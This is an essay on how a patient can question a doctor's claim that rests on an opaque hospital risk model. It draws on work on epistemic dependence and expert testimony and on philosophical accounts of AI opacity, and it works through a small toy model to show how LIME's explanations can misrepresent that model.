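# Questioning expert claims that rest on opaque machine-learning models, and the limits of explainable AI

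## Questioning an expert, and what makes a model opaque

People who take advice from an expert can seldom repeat the expert's work, so they test the advice by questioning whoever gives it. Interrogation here means asking about a claim's reasons, evidence, assumptions and possible errors. The advisee is the person who must decide whether to accept the claim, such as a patient, an official, a judge or a juror. Some expert claims now rest on machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from data how to turn inputs into outputs instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A model is opaque if people cannot follow its steps from input to output well enough to assess them. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to solve this problem, mostly by using a separate method to explain a model's output after the model has produced it.

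Suppose a patient on a general hospital ward feels fairly well, but a doctor says that the patient's risk of rapid deterioration is high and recommends a move to a unit with closer monitoring. When the patient asks why, the doctor answers that the hospital's model gives a high risk score. The model uses vital signs, laboratory results and entries from the medical record, but the doctor did not build it and does not know how it combines them. The patient wants to test the claim before agreeing to the move.

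### Why laypeople depend on experts

Even without the model, the patient could check very little of what the doctor knows. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig counts the belief as rational even though the layperson may never have carried out the inquiry, may lack the training or talent to do so, and may not understand the evidence when the expert explains it. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and increasingly so as the society learned more.

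On Hardwig's view, patients should not diagnose themselves, even after reading up on their condition. A patient may raise an objection, and the doctor may concede that it has some force, but only someone with the doctor's training can judge whether it matters. Good questions will expose a few quacks and incompetents, but "only the more obvious ones". Hardwig allows one important exception, which is that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer on the ground that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such charges carry more weight from a layperson than from a fellow expert, because fellow experts can test the argument itself and will discover the bias.

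Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it came about. A chain of trust is sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence. In the hospital, the chain runs from the patient to the doctor, then to the model and the people who built and tested it.

Hardwig held that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that thesis but accepts that laypeople depend on experts. For the patient, what a layperson can find out about an expert matters more than whether those findings count as evidence for the claim.

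### Goldman's five sources of evidence

There are two broad ways to decide whom to believe when experts conflict, according to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024): assess the issue yourself, or assess the reliability of the people testifying. The first is unpromising, since the experts' training gives them the advantage. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took the second way, and argued against Hardwig that a novice's trust need not be blind. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons can still have other reasons for thinking that the expert's are good. Goldman's novice is choosing between two rival experts and has five possible sources of evidence:

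- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of their expertise by third parties, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Arguments give a novice limited help in judging an expert. Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and the novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. But a novice can sometimes follow how a debate between experts goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other does not answer the rebuttals, that is some evidence that the first has superior expertise. Quick, polished answers are much weaker evidence, because a witness can be coached to give them. Our patient has only one doctor and so cannot compare experts in this way.

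Agreement is easy to overrate. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and that a second expert, Y, concurs. In Bayesian terms, X's belief supports H to the extent that X was more likely to hold it if H is true than if H is false. Goldman shows that Y's agreement multiplies this support by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

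If Y repeats whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the second opinion adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only some of the time but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. To add weight, Y must have some independent way to judge whether X is right, such as a separate examination or a critical look at X's reasons. A second doctor who only reads the same score has no independent way to judge it.

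Credentials have a related weakness. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, because people certify an expert for mastering methods and facts that they themselves accept. A bias shared by a whole field will therefore affect its credentials too. An individual expert's interests are often easier to discover than a field-wide bias. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

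Track records may be the best of the five sources. Goldman argues that novices can use them, even though judging past answers seems to require expertise, because a statement that only an expert can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. A forecast of deterioration can be checked in a similar way, but if staff act on the warning and the patient stays well, nobody learns whether the warning was right. Track records can also be hard to obtain. Goldman notes that jurors cannot go out and collect the records of the witnesses in front of them, and a hospital patient is not much better off.

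### Walton's six critical questions

Goldman's list covers what an advisee might learn about an expert, and the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton worked on what to ask one. *Justification of Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, 2005) sets out the argument from expert opinion as a pattern with three premises: E is an expert in a domain, E asserts that A is true, and A lies within that domain. The conclusion is that A may plausibly be taken to be true. The argument is defeasible, meaning that it holds provisionally and can fail when new information comes in. Six questions go with it, and the right-hand column phrases them as the patient would ask them.

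| Question | What it asks | The patient's version |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert? | How much experience do you have with cases like mine? |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | Is this forecast a matter of medicine or of statistics, and which do you know? |
| Opinion | What did E actually assert that implies A? | Does the score refer to rapid deterioration, or to something else that you read that way? |
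| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable? | Does anyone gain if I move to the other unit? |
| Consistency | Does A fit with what other experts assert? | Would another doctor who examined me agree? |
| Backup evidence | Does E's assertion rest on evidence? | What is it about me that makes the risk high? |

In the 2005 paper, asking any of the six questions suspends the argument until the proponent answers. *On a razor's edge* (Walton, 2014) makes the burden of proof depend on the question. The questioner can ask for backup evidence without supporting the request, and the argument fails if the proponent produces none. The proponent may dismiss doubts about trustworthiness or consistency until the questioner provides evidence of unreliability or disagreement. The other three questions challenge the premises themselves. A patient who asks "what is it about me?" is therefore entitled to an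 answer straight away, while a patient who hints at a financial motive must first support the suggestion with evidence.

Some critics would not presume, even provisionally, that experts are right. *On a razor's edge* discusses a 2013 objection by Moti Mizrahi, who holds that "an expert says so" gives a claim little or no support, because studies find experts only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that this reduces the argument to a single premise and ignores the questions that are supposed to come with it. Experts' error rates surely vary a great deal between fields, which seems a good reason to ask the questions each time instead of deciding in advance whether to trust experts.

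Walton's advice to question one's doctor sounds more hopeful than Hardwig's advice to defer, though the two are compatible. A patient can learn something by asking for evidence, even without being able to judge the answer as a specialist would. The patient can notice, for example, when the doctor gives no answer or one that has nothing to do with the patient's case. But this method depends on someone having the answers, and a doctor who relies on an opaque model may lack some of them.

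### How a model is trained, and why its rule may be unreadable

A model like the hospital's starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets without anyone writing down the rule. The developers collect records of past patients, each with a set of measurements and the outcome that followed. The program runs the measurements through the formula, compares the resulting score with the actual outcome, and computes a penalty, called the loss, which grows with the error. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, shifts each one slightly in that direction, and repeats the process many times over the whole collection. In the notation of *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022), training searches for a function f̂ that minimizes the expected loss, E[L(f̂(X), Y)], where X stands for the inputs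 and Y for the outcomes. Afterwards, the developers test the model on records they held back.

Some trained models are readable all the same. In linear regression the formula is

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is a measurement, such as pulse or age, and each b is the amount by which the prediction changes when that measurement rises by one unit. A doctor could recompute the score with a pocket calculator, and could also dispute one of the coefficients. This is an interpretable model: people can read its rule and check it directly.

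A deep neural network is built from layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, puts it through a nonlinear function and passes the result on, so by the last layer the measurements have been combined many times. The network may have billions of weights. Anyone who has the file can look up every weight and redo the arithmetic, so Duede grants that such networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense. But one cannot in general say what fact about the patient a weight or group of weights represents, or why it should count. Random forests, which pool the results of many decision trees, are an intermediate case. A person could in principle decipher each part, but the whole is too large to take in.

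### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguishes three reasons a patient may be unable to find out how the model works. The first is secrecy. The company that sold the model may refuse to disclose it, or the hospital may have agreed to keep it confidential. The second is lack of training, since most doctors and patients lack the specialist skill of reading code and statistics. The third is the complexity and scale of machine learning itself, which optimizes over far more dimensions than human reasoning can handle. A court order could end the secrecy, and a hired statistician could make up for the lack of training, but neither would make a large network's rule readable. Explainable AI chiefly addresses this third kind of opacity.

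Philosophers of science had met a similar problem in computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Because the definition is relative to a person and a time, it suits the hospital case, where a linear model may be opaque to the patient until someone explains it.

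The definition's weak point is the phrase "epistemically relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, asks how finely one should divide a computation. If the steps are few and large, a scientist can know them all, and the process is not opaque. If they are millions of single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits trained models better, because a team could verify every multiplication behind the patient's score and still be unable to tell the patient why the risk is high.

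Some uses of a model are unaffected by its opacity. Duede describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of knots from others. Its accuracy of about 78% indicated that a connection probably existed and where to look for it, which gave them a conjecture to prove by ordinary means. The proof did not depend on how the network reached its predictions. In the hospital, however, the doctor's claim rests on the score itself, and no proof will follow. Duede accepts that accuracy on held-back records gives such an output real support, though typically less than most disciplines require for a finding.

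### Explanations, and three ways to judge them

Hospitals can respond to opacity by choosing an interpretable model, which lets people read the rule that produced the score. Or they can keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. This explanation is separate from the model and has its own errors, which depend on how the method computes it.

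A fuller explanation does not always help, even when it comes from a person. The Cambridge dissertation *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust* uses the relation between novice and expert as a model for that between user and AI system. It gives the example of a physician who explains in full how she chose the doses and timings of a cancer treatment. The patient probably lacks the expertise to see that the reasoning supports the conclusion.

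Suppose the hospital's screen displays "rising breathing rate" as the main reason for the high score. The doctor finds this convincing because a rising breathing rate is a familiar warning sign. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is accurate. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents what the model did. Perhaps the breathing rate barely affected the score, and most of it came from someone having ordered a certain blood test during the night. The explanation would then be plausible but unfaithful. Reliability is how often the model's outputs are right on cases like the one at hand. The model could still be reliable here, since doctors tend to order that test when they are worried about a patient. A faithful explanation would have named the blood test. This would have seemed odd to the patient, but it would have been open to dispute,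 because the doctor may know that this particular test was routine.

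## What an expert cannot answer when the claim comes from an opaque model

The patient on the ward can still ask the doctor all six of Walton's questions, and the doctor can answer most of them. The doctor answers the request for evidence least well, and Walton allows a questioner to make that request without supporting it.

### Putting Walton's questions to the doctor

The doctor can easily answer the question about expertise by describing years of training and work with similar patients. These credentials support the doctor's own judgment more than they support the score, which the doctor did not produce. The patient also needs to know how often the model's scores have been right for people of a similar age and condition. Somebody at the hospital or the company may have those figures, and counting correct forecasts does not require reading the model's weights.

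Whether the claim falls within the doctor's field is a more awkward question. The forecast is a statistical claim about a medical event, and the doctor knows only the medicine. When reporting the score, the doctor is passing on a claim from outside the field and is almost as dependent on others as Hardwig's layperson.

The patient can also find out what the score predicts. The developers had to define an outcome before training the model, so its documentation should state whether "deterioration" means a cardiac arrest, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or something else, and within how many hours. The patient can still question whether the people involved are trustworthy. The doctor can say whether anyone gains from the move, and the company clearly has a financial interest. A model can't be honest or dishonest, so any suspicion of bad faith has to be about the people who built, sold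 or chose it.

A second model is less help than a second doctor, who can examine the patient and agree or disagree with the first. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes "training opacity": learning algorithms are highly sensitive to tiny changes in the training data, including the order in which the records arrive. Two models trained on the same past patients could therefore score the current patient differently. If two doctors disagreed, the patient could ask each for their reasons and compare them, which isn't possible with two opaque models.

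The remaining request is for backup evidence about what makes this patient's risk high. The doctor can list what went into the model, but not which entries mattered or how they combined. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* describes a similar case in dermatology, where a black-box system does not explain why it classified one skin lesion as malignant and another as benign. The patient's doctor also cannot say beforehand what would lower the score, and can only enter new readings later and see what score comes out. A doctor who had reached the same view by examining the patient might say, "If your breathing settles by this evening, I would leave you here." The patient could then watch for that and hold the doctor to it.

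Doctors have a professional duty to explain their diagnoses. According to *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, they should be able to trace the steps that led to a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. Doctors also need these explanations for their own work. *Critical Engagement* argues that when doctors can see a model's reasons, they can assess them as they would a colleague's and revise their own judgment accordingly. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* treats explanation as part of the care that doctors owe to patients, though it objects only to doctors using a model without understanding the reasons for its output.

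Other patients also have an interest in the answer, because closely monitored beds are scarce and giving one person such a bed may keep another out. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that if people will be treated differently because of a machine's conclusions, there is reason to prefer systems whose reasoning they can trace.

### The argument from opacity

These observations suggest an argument against accepting the doctor's claim. In numbered steps, it runs as follows:

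1. An advisee who cannot check an expert's claim directly should accept it only if it stands up to questioning, including questions about the evidence for it in the advisee's own case.
2. A claim can stand up to those questions only if somebody can answer them, whether the expert or a person on whom the expert relies.
3. When the claim rests on the output of an opaque model, the evidence for it in the advisee's own case lies in the steps by which the model turned that person's data into the output.
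4. Nobody can follow those steps well enough to say what the evidence was.
5. Therefore nobody can answer the advisee's questions about evidence, and the advisee should not accept the claim.

Premise 4 nearly restates what "opaque" means, and premise 2 is hard to deny, so the strength of the argument depends on premises 1 and 3. Premise 1 sets a demanding standard for accepting what experts say. Premise 3 locates the evidence inside the model, which leaves out anything people can learn about the model from outside.

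### Koskinen on trust in science

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, makes a related argument about research. Like the physicists in Hardwig's example, scientists have to take much of one another's work unchecked. Many philosophers infer that science depends on trust and not just on reliance, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. Trust can be betrayed, as when a colleague invents data, whereas an alarm clock we rely on can only disappoint us. Scientists have grounds for this trust because they train one another, review one another's papers and keep records that let others check the work later. Koskinen calls this position the necessary trust view and accepts it.

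Scientists also depend on instruments that they do not understand. This is compatible with the necessary trust view as long as someone understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers. Similarly, a biologist who uses an unfamiliar microscope trusts its makers to have followed accepted procedures and made acceptable value judgments where the design required them.

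Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this arrangement. Nobody can trust the system in the required sense, because it is not an agent. Its developers are agents, but they cannot fully grasp how it reaches its results, because it is opaque in Humphreys's essential sense, meaning that no human being could know all the relevant elements. So no accountable person can answer for every step, and scientists rely on the system blindly.

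Koskinen gives the example of a small printed patch, designed by researchers in 2018, that makes image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but could miss an equally serious mistake that looked sensible, and cannot monitor the process for such mistakes. Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system might count as a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for the whole. With an ordinary instrument, the scientist can explain the process to colleagues or trust the developers to do so, but neither is possible with an opaque system.

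Koskinen concludes that the accepted theory of trust in science does not fit what scientists now do. This conclusion is narrower than the argument from opacity, and it leaves open that a better theory might fit. It also does not apply to cases like Duede's knots, where the network only suggests a conjecture.

The hospital's chain of trust has the same gap. Hardwig required such a chain to end with somebody who has the evidence. The doctor trusts the company, but its engineers know only how they trained the model and how well it did in tests, not why this patient's score is high.

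### True belief without knowledge

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor who relies on an opaque model may believe something true and still not know it, even if the model is nearly always right. In their example, an opaque system predicts a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable and forms a true belief from its output. But AI systems can malfunction, the doctor cannot check whether this output is correct, and a mistake would be serious. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the doctor is lucky to be right and so lacks knowledge, which is incompatible with luck.

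This relies on what epistemologists call the safety condition, under which a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false. This usually means that the belief must also be true in very similar situations where the person forms it in the same way. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right fails this test, since a minute later the same method would have given a false belief. Schmidt and colleagues use their own version, Safety\*, which concerns how easily the belief could be false relative to the doctor's perspective. From that perspective, it could easily be false despite the evidence of reliability.

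The argument depends heavily on this shift to the doctor's perspective. If we asked instead how the system actually behaves, a robust one might go wrong only in far-fetched circumstances, and the doctor's belief would be safe even though the doctor could not tell. The argument may also prove too much. A doctor who reads a potassium level from a laboratory report has usually not checked the machine that measured it, yet few people would deny that the doctor knows the level. The two cases do differ, because the laboratory can rerun the sample on another machine and its staff understand how such machines fail.

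Even if the argument succeeds, the patient could still reasonably act on the score, as people do with other probabilities when they don't know what will happen. But the doctor would no longer be entitled to say, "I know that you are at high risk." The doctor could still say, "The model puts you at high risk, and it is usually right about patients like you." That is a more modest claim, and the patient could then ask about the model's record.

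### Value judgments that escape questioning

Even if the score is an accurate probability, someone still has to decide how high it must be before the hospital acts, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. People who accept or reject a hypothesis may be wrong, and how much evidence they should require depends partly on the harm an error would cause.

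A simple calculation shows how this works on the ward. Let p be the probability that a patient will deteriorate, M the harm of missing a real case and F the harm of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary move that takes up a bed. If M and F are the only harms that count, raising the alarm does less expected harm than staying silent when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives the threshold

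p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. Among patients at that threshold, the hospital accepts 19 false alarms for each real case. If a missed case is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. A patient with a 12% risk is therefore "high risk" under the first policy but not under the second. The patient might disagree with the hospital about how bad an unnecessary move would be, but can't tell from a screen that shows only "high risk" that the label depends on that judgment.

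A threshold is at least a single number, and the patient can ask who chose it and why. Developers make other value judgments earlier. They can make missed cases count for more in the loss, but that judgment then affects all the weights, and nobody can recover it by inspecting them. They also have to choose a measurable stand-in for what they care about. The developers of one system for directing patients to extra health programs used spending on care as a measure of need. Black patients tended to have less money to spend on care than other equally ill patients, so the system put them at a disadvantage. Good records of the design would let a questioner find such a choice, although the developers themselves may not have foreseen its effects.

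Nobody chooses some of the value-laden features of a model. Training finds whatever pattern reduces the loss, and the developers may never have considered that pattern. A classifier for skin lesions learned to associate rulers with cancer because malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. In a less obvious case, the hospital's model might predict sudden collapse well but slow decline poorly, which would favor one group of patients over another. Because nobody decided on that balance, no design document would mention it, and asking the developers about their motives would not reveal it. Someone would have to think of comparing results for the two groups, and then do it.

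Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that higher stakes increase both the external and internal demands on an opaque model. Externally, researchers need more independent evidence that the patterns in the model hold in the world. Internally, they need better verification that the patterns they have extracted from the model are the ones it really uses. Sullivan compares a network that tells melanomas from healthy moles with one that classifies people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The two use roughly the same method and are about equally opaque. But doctors already judge moles by their appearance, so the melanoma network has medical evidence behind it. The sexual orientation network needs much stronger evidence, because it was supposed to support a disputed hormonal theory of sexual orientation and because judging character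 from faces has long been used to justify racism and eugenics. Its makers found that it gave great weight to superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle, which have nothing to do with the theory.

Sullivan asks when scientists may use a model to explain something, and deliberately sets aside whether a hospital should use one. The external demand readily applies in hospitals too, because a mistake there can kill a patient. It is less clear whether the internal demand does, because a hospital could decide that it needs a model to predict well but not to explain anything.

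### Are human experts any less opaque?

The most serious objection to the argument from opacity is that it would also rule out much of what people already accept. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* points out that many areas of medicine already tolerate a lack of explanation, and that opacity would not set AI apart from them if only health outcomes counted. Doctors, for example, have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work.

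Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares opaque AI to human experts, whose reasoning is also a black box to most people. Ross agrees with Hardwig that deferring to experts is reasonable, and adds that it is ethical. Patients can defer because universities, licensing boards and professional bodies certify experts and can withdraw the certificate, and because many experts with independent training tend to reach the same conclusions. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy. If institutions could establish trustworthiness another way, society could use opaque AI as it uses experts.

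Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert, and would allow an opaque model in a serious matter only if no transparent model could practically do the job and the developers cannot explain the model in the time available, rather than just being unwilling to spend the money. The hospital's model would fail the first condition if a simple formula predicted deterioration equally well.

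Ross also concedes that institutions for certifying human experts earned their standing over a long history, which AI lacks. One suggestion is to measure a model's history in epochs, or passes through the training data, since a network may complete a huge number of them in a few years. This is unconvincing because repeated passes over the same records do not show how a model performs on new patients. The other, better suggestion is to build several models with different designs and different training data and see whether they agree. This comes close to Goldman's requirement that a second opinion have some independent way of being right.

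A doctor's reasoning may be opaque to the patient, but other doctors can look at the same chart and say that the conclusion does not follow. A licensing board relies on people who can assess such reasoning when it certifies a doctor. Nobody can follow an opaque model's steps, so whoever certifies the model has to go by its results.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, denies that the difference is so great, because experts do not fully understand themselves either. He argues against Koskinen that "taking responsibility" for a system could mean either fully understanding how it works inside or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Peters thinks Koskinen's argument needs the first meaning, which he considers an impossibly high standard. Parents are responsible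 for what a three-year-old does, though they often have no idea why the child did it. The standard would also give developers an easy excuse, because they could disclaim responsibility for whatever they did not understand.

The example of the child is not very persuasive. A parent can take responsibility for a broken window by paying for it, but an offer to pay for damage does not answer a patient who asks for evidence. Koskinen made much the same distinction in a 2024 response, arguing that developers can be morally or legally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed responsibility for its conclusions.

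Peters has a better argument about researchers. Koskinen agrees that scientists are unaware of some of the assumptions and mental processes behind their conclusions. If answering for a conclusion required fully understanding the process that produced it, no scientist could answer for anything. The reasons scientists give may also be rationalizations, put together afterwards because they sound plausible and fit the data. Explainable AI can supply the same kind of reasons for a model's output.

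Koskinen anticipated part of this. In science, the justification for a claim does not have to match the thinking that led to it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, as long as others can repeat the experiment that supports it. Koskinen argues that with an opaque model there may be no such separate justification, only a more or less accurate analysis of what the model did. Koskinen limits this reply to science and grants that people accept opaque human judgment as a basis for decisions elsewhere. Hospital practice seems to fall between the two. A nurse's feeling that a patient "looks wrong" is reason enough to call a doctor, but the doctor would examine the patient before ordering a move. A high score could likewise be a reason to look more closely.

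In a second article, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She points to amyloid plaques in a particular region, mentions her training on thousands of scans and reports that her past classifications were highly accurate. These are good public reasons, whatever mental process led to her diagnosis. Peters argues that an opaque model with a suitable explanation method can provide the same kinds of reasons: a highlighted region, details of training and an accuracy figure.

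The training and the accuracy figure do carry over, but the highlighted region is a harder case. Pointing to plaques works because another specialist can look at them and judge whether they support the diagnosis. If the model's explanation also highlights plaques, the specialist can do the same, and the plaques then count as evidence whether or not the model used them. But opaque models are useful partly because they pick up patterns that specialists do not recognize. If the highlighted region means nothing to a specialist, the explanation supports the diagnosis only if it is faithful to the model, and even then it shows only where the model's evidence lay. Peters's conditions for trusting developers include explanations that are "sufficiently faithful" to the model, and he accepts that current methods may be far from meeting all of his conditions.

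Peters himself mentions a further difference between people and models that counts against the comparison. People can regulate what they later think and do to fit the explanations they have given, so a stated reason can become a real one even if it wasn't at first. Current explainable AI systems cannot do this. Suppose the doctor recommends the move "because your breathing rate has gone above 24." Perhaps this is a rationalization and the real cause was a hunch, but the doctor has now said it in front of others. If another patient's breathing rate reaches 26 the next day and the doctor does nothing, a nurse can ask why, and the doctor will have to act, point to a relevant difference or withdraw the reason.

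A post-hoc explanation has no such effect on the model. If the screen attributes the score to a rising breathing rate, the model's weights do not change. The next patient with the same breathing rate may get a low score, and no one will have broken a commitment. So a patient can learn something from a doctor's stated reason even when it poorly describes how the doctor reached the view, but an unfaithful explanation of a model does not help the patient predict what the model will do next.

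Peters replies that developers can do the regulating for the model by monitoring and constraining it until it performs reliably and its explanations are faithful enough. In *Living with Uncertainty* he describes developers who estimate how much each input contributes to a classifier's outputs, remove or change the inputs that contribute little, retrain the classifier and measure again. This is a real commitment, but the developers make it, and it concerns the next version of the model. The patient's doctor cannot rely on it during a bedside conversation. Developers can also keep it only if they find out when the explanations do not match how the model works.

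### AlphaFold2 and tested reliability

Ortmann (2025) answers Koskinen differently, arguing in *Of Opaque Oracles* that nobody needs to understand the system at all. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks. Every two years since 1994, research groups have taken part in a blind experiment in which they predict structures before the measured ones become public, and independent assessors score the results. In the fourteenth round, AlphaFold2's predictions were often essentially indistinguishable from structures measured in laboratories.

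According to Ortmann, scientists who rely on AlphaFold2 need it to be reliable, but they do not need anyone to understand everything it learned in training. Researchers must have compellingly shown by experiment that it is reliable in the relevant context, and those researchers must deserve trust. Ortmann's view still includes Koskinen's accountable people, but they answer for the tests and not for the steps inside the network.

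Philosophers disagree about how much this changes. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are new to philosophy, whereas Ortmann finds no new problem. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) notes that AlphaFold also produces untested predictions and does not reveal the principles behind its success. The paper sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. It keeps the first two and rejects the third, drawing on an account in which scientific knowledge need not belong to any individual. If that is right, a medical community might know something through a model even though the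 bedside doctor described by Schmidt and colleagues does not.

AlphaFold2 is an unusually favorable case. A protein's structure does not depend on what anyone predicts about it, and laboratories can measure it independently. On the ward, the warnings change the outcomes, and hospital routines change too. Suppose the model relies on the overnight blood test as a sign that doctors are worried. If the hospital then starts ordering the test for every patient, the old record no longer shows how reliable the model is. Someone who knew what the model relied on would see the problem immediately, but with only the record they would have to wait for errors to accumulate.

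### Which premises survive

None of these critics disputes premise 4 for the largest models. Peters defends approximate explanations, and Ortmann's testers do not look inside the network. Premise 2 also holds, since even a distinguished expert cannot answer a question that nobody can answer.

Premise 3 is too narrow. A record of correct forecasts for similar patients is also evidence about this patient, and it comes from outside the model's steps. The premise still holds for reasons specific to this patient. If those reasons exist only inside the model, nobody can produce them on request unless a faithful explanation recovers them or a doctor independently finds the same signs.

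Premise 1 fails as a general rule. It would forbid biologists from relying on AlphaFold2 and patients from taking effective drugs that nobody can explain. A weaker rule is easier to defend. It would let an advisee accept a claim without case-specific reasons if accountable people have tested the model on similar cases, with more thorough testing where a mistake would do more harm. This rule also weakens the conclusion. The patient cannot test the score by asking for its reasons, but may still have good grounds to accept it.

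Suppose eight in ten patients with this score do deteriorate. That is a good reason to move, but the patient may still wonder whether they are one of the other two. A doctor who knew that the score came mostly from a routine blood test could say so and might advise staying, but one who knows only the figure has to give all ten patients the same advice.

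## What the common explanation methods compute

A doctor who wants to know which entries in a patient's record produced a score can run an explanation method on the model. Feature attribution methods, such as LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, give each input a number for its share in the output. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Researchers introduced these four methods between 2013 and 2017, and all are still in use in 2026.

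### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose the hospital's model had only three yes/no inputs. A is a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. B is low blood pressure. C means that the patient's chest X-ray came from a portable machine, which staff wheel to the bedside. Each letter equals 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, and the model computes

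risk = 0.1 + 0.6 × A × B + 0.2 × C

High lactate and low blood pressure therefore raise the risk only when they occur together.

| Findings | Fixed scanner | Portable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both A and B | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The patient has all three findings, so the risk is 0.9, which is above the hospital's alarm threshold of 0.5. This formula is short enough to understand without an explanation method, and because we know it, we can see exactly what information each method keeps and loses.

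### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain one output of any model. It builds a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate an opaque one and then read in its place. The surrogate only has to match the opaque model on cases close to the one at hand. The procedure has five steps:

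1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognize, such as findings in a record, words in a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off random parts.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the further the copy is from the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

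If f is the opaque model, g the surrogate and z an altered copy of the case x, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off. Ω penalizes complexity, which in the original version of LIME means ruling out any formula with more than K terms. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

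The toy model has only eight possible cases, so there is no need to sample. If all eight get equal weight, the best linear formula is

−0.05 + 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.2C

A linear formula cannot represent an effect that occurs only when A and B are both present, so the fit divides their joint effect of 0.6 equally between them. For this patient it gives 0.75 instead of 0.9. It is wrong by 0.15 in all eight cases, and gives a patient with none of the findings a negative risk. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggested estimating the misfit and showing it to the user.

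The coefficients also depend on the weights. If every switched-off finding halves a copy's weight, the coefficients of A and B rise to 0.4 and the surrogate gives this patient 0.83. As the weighting narrows further, both coefficients approach 0.6. Each figure is correct for its weighting, because a LIME coefficient describes how much the score tends to differ with and without a finding among similar cases, and the user decides how similar those cases have to be.

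The user also chooses K. With K = 2, the surrogate keeps A and B and drops C, which has the smallest coefficient, so a screen showing only the top two reasons would omit the portable machine.

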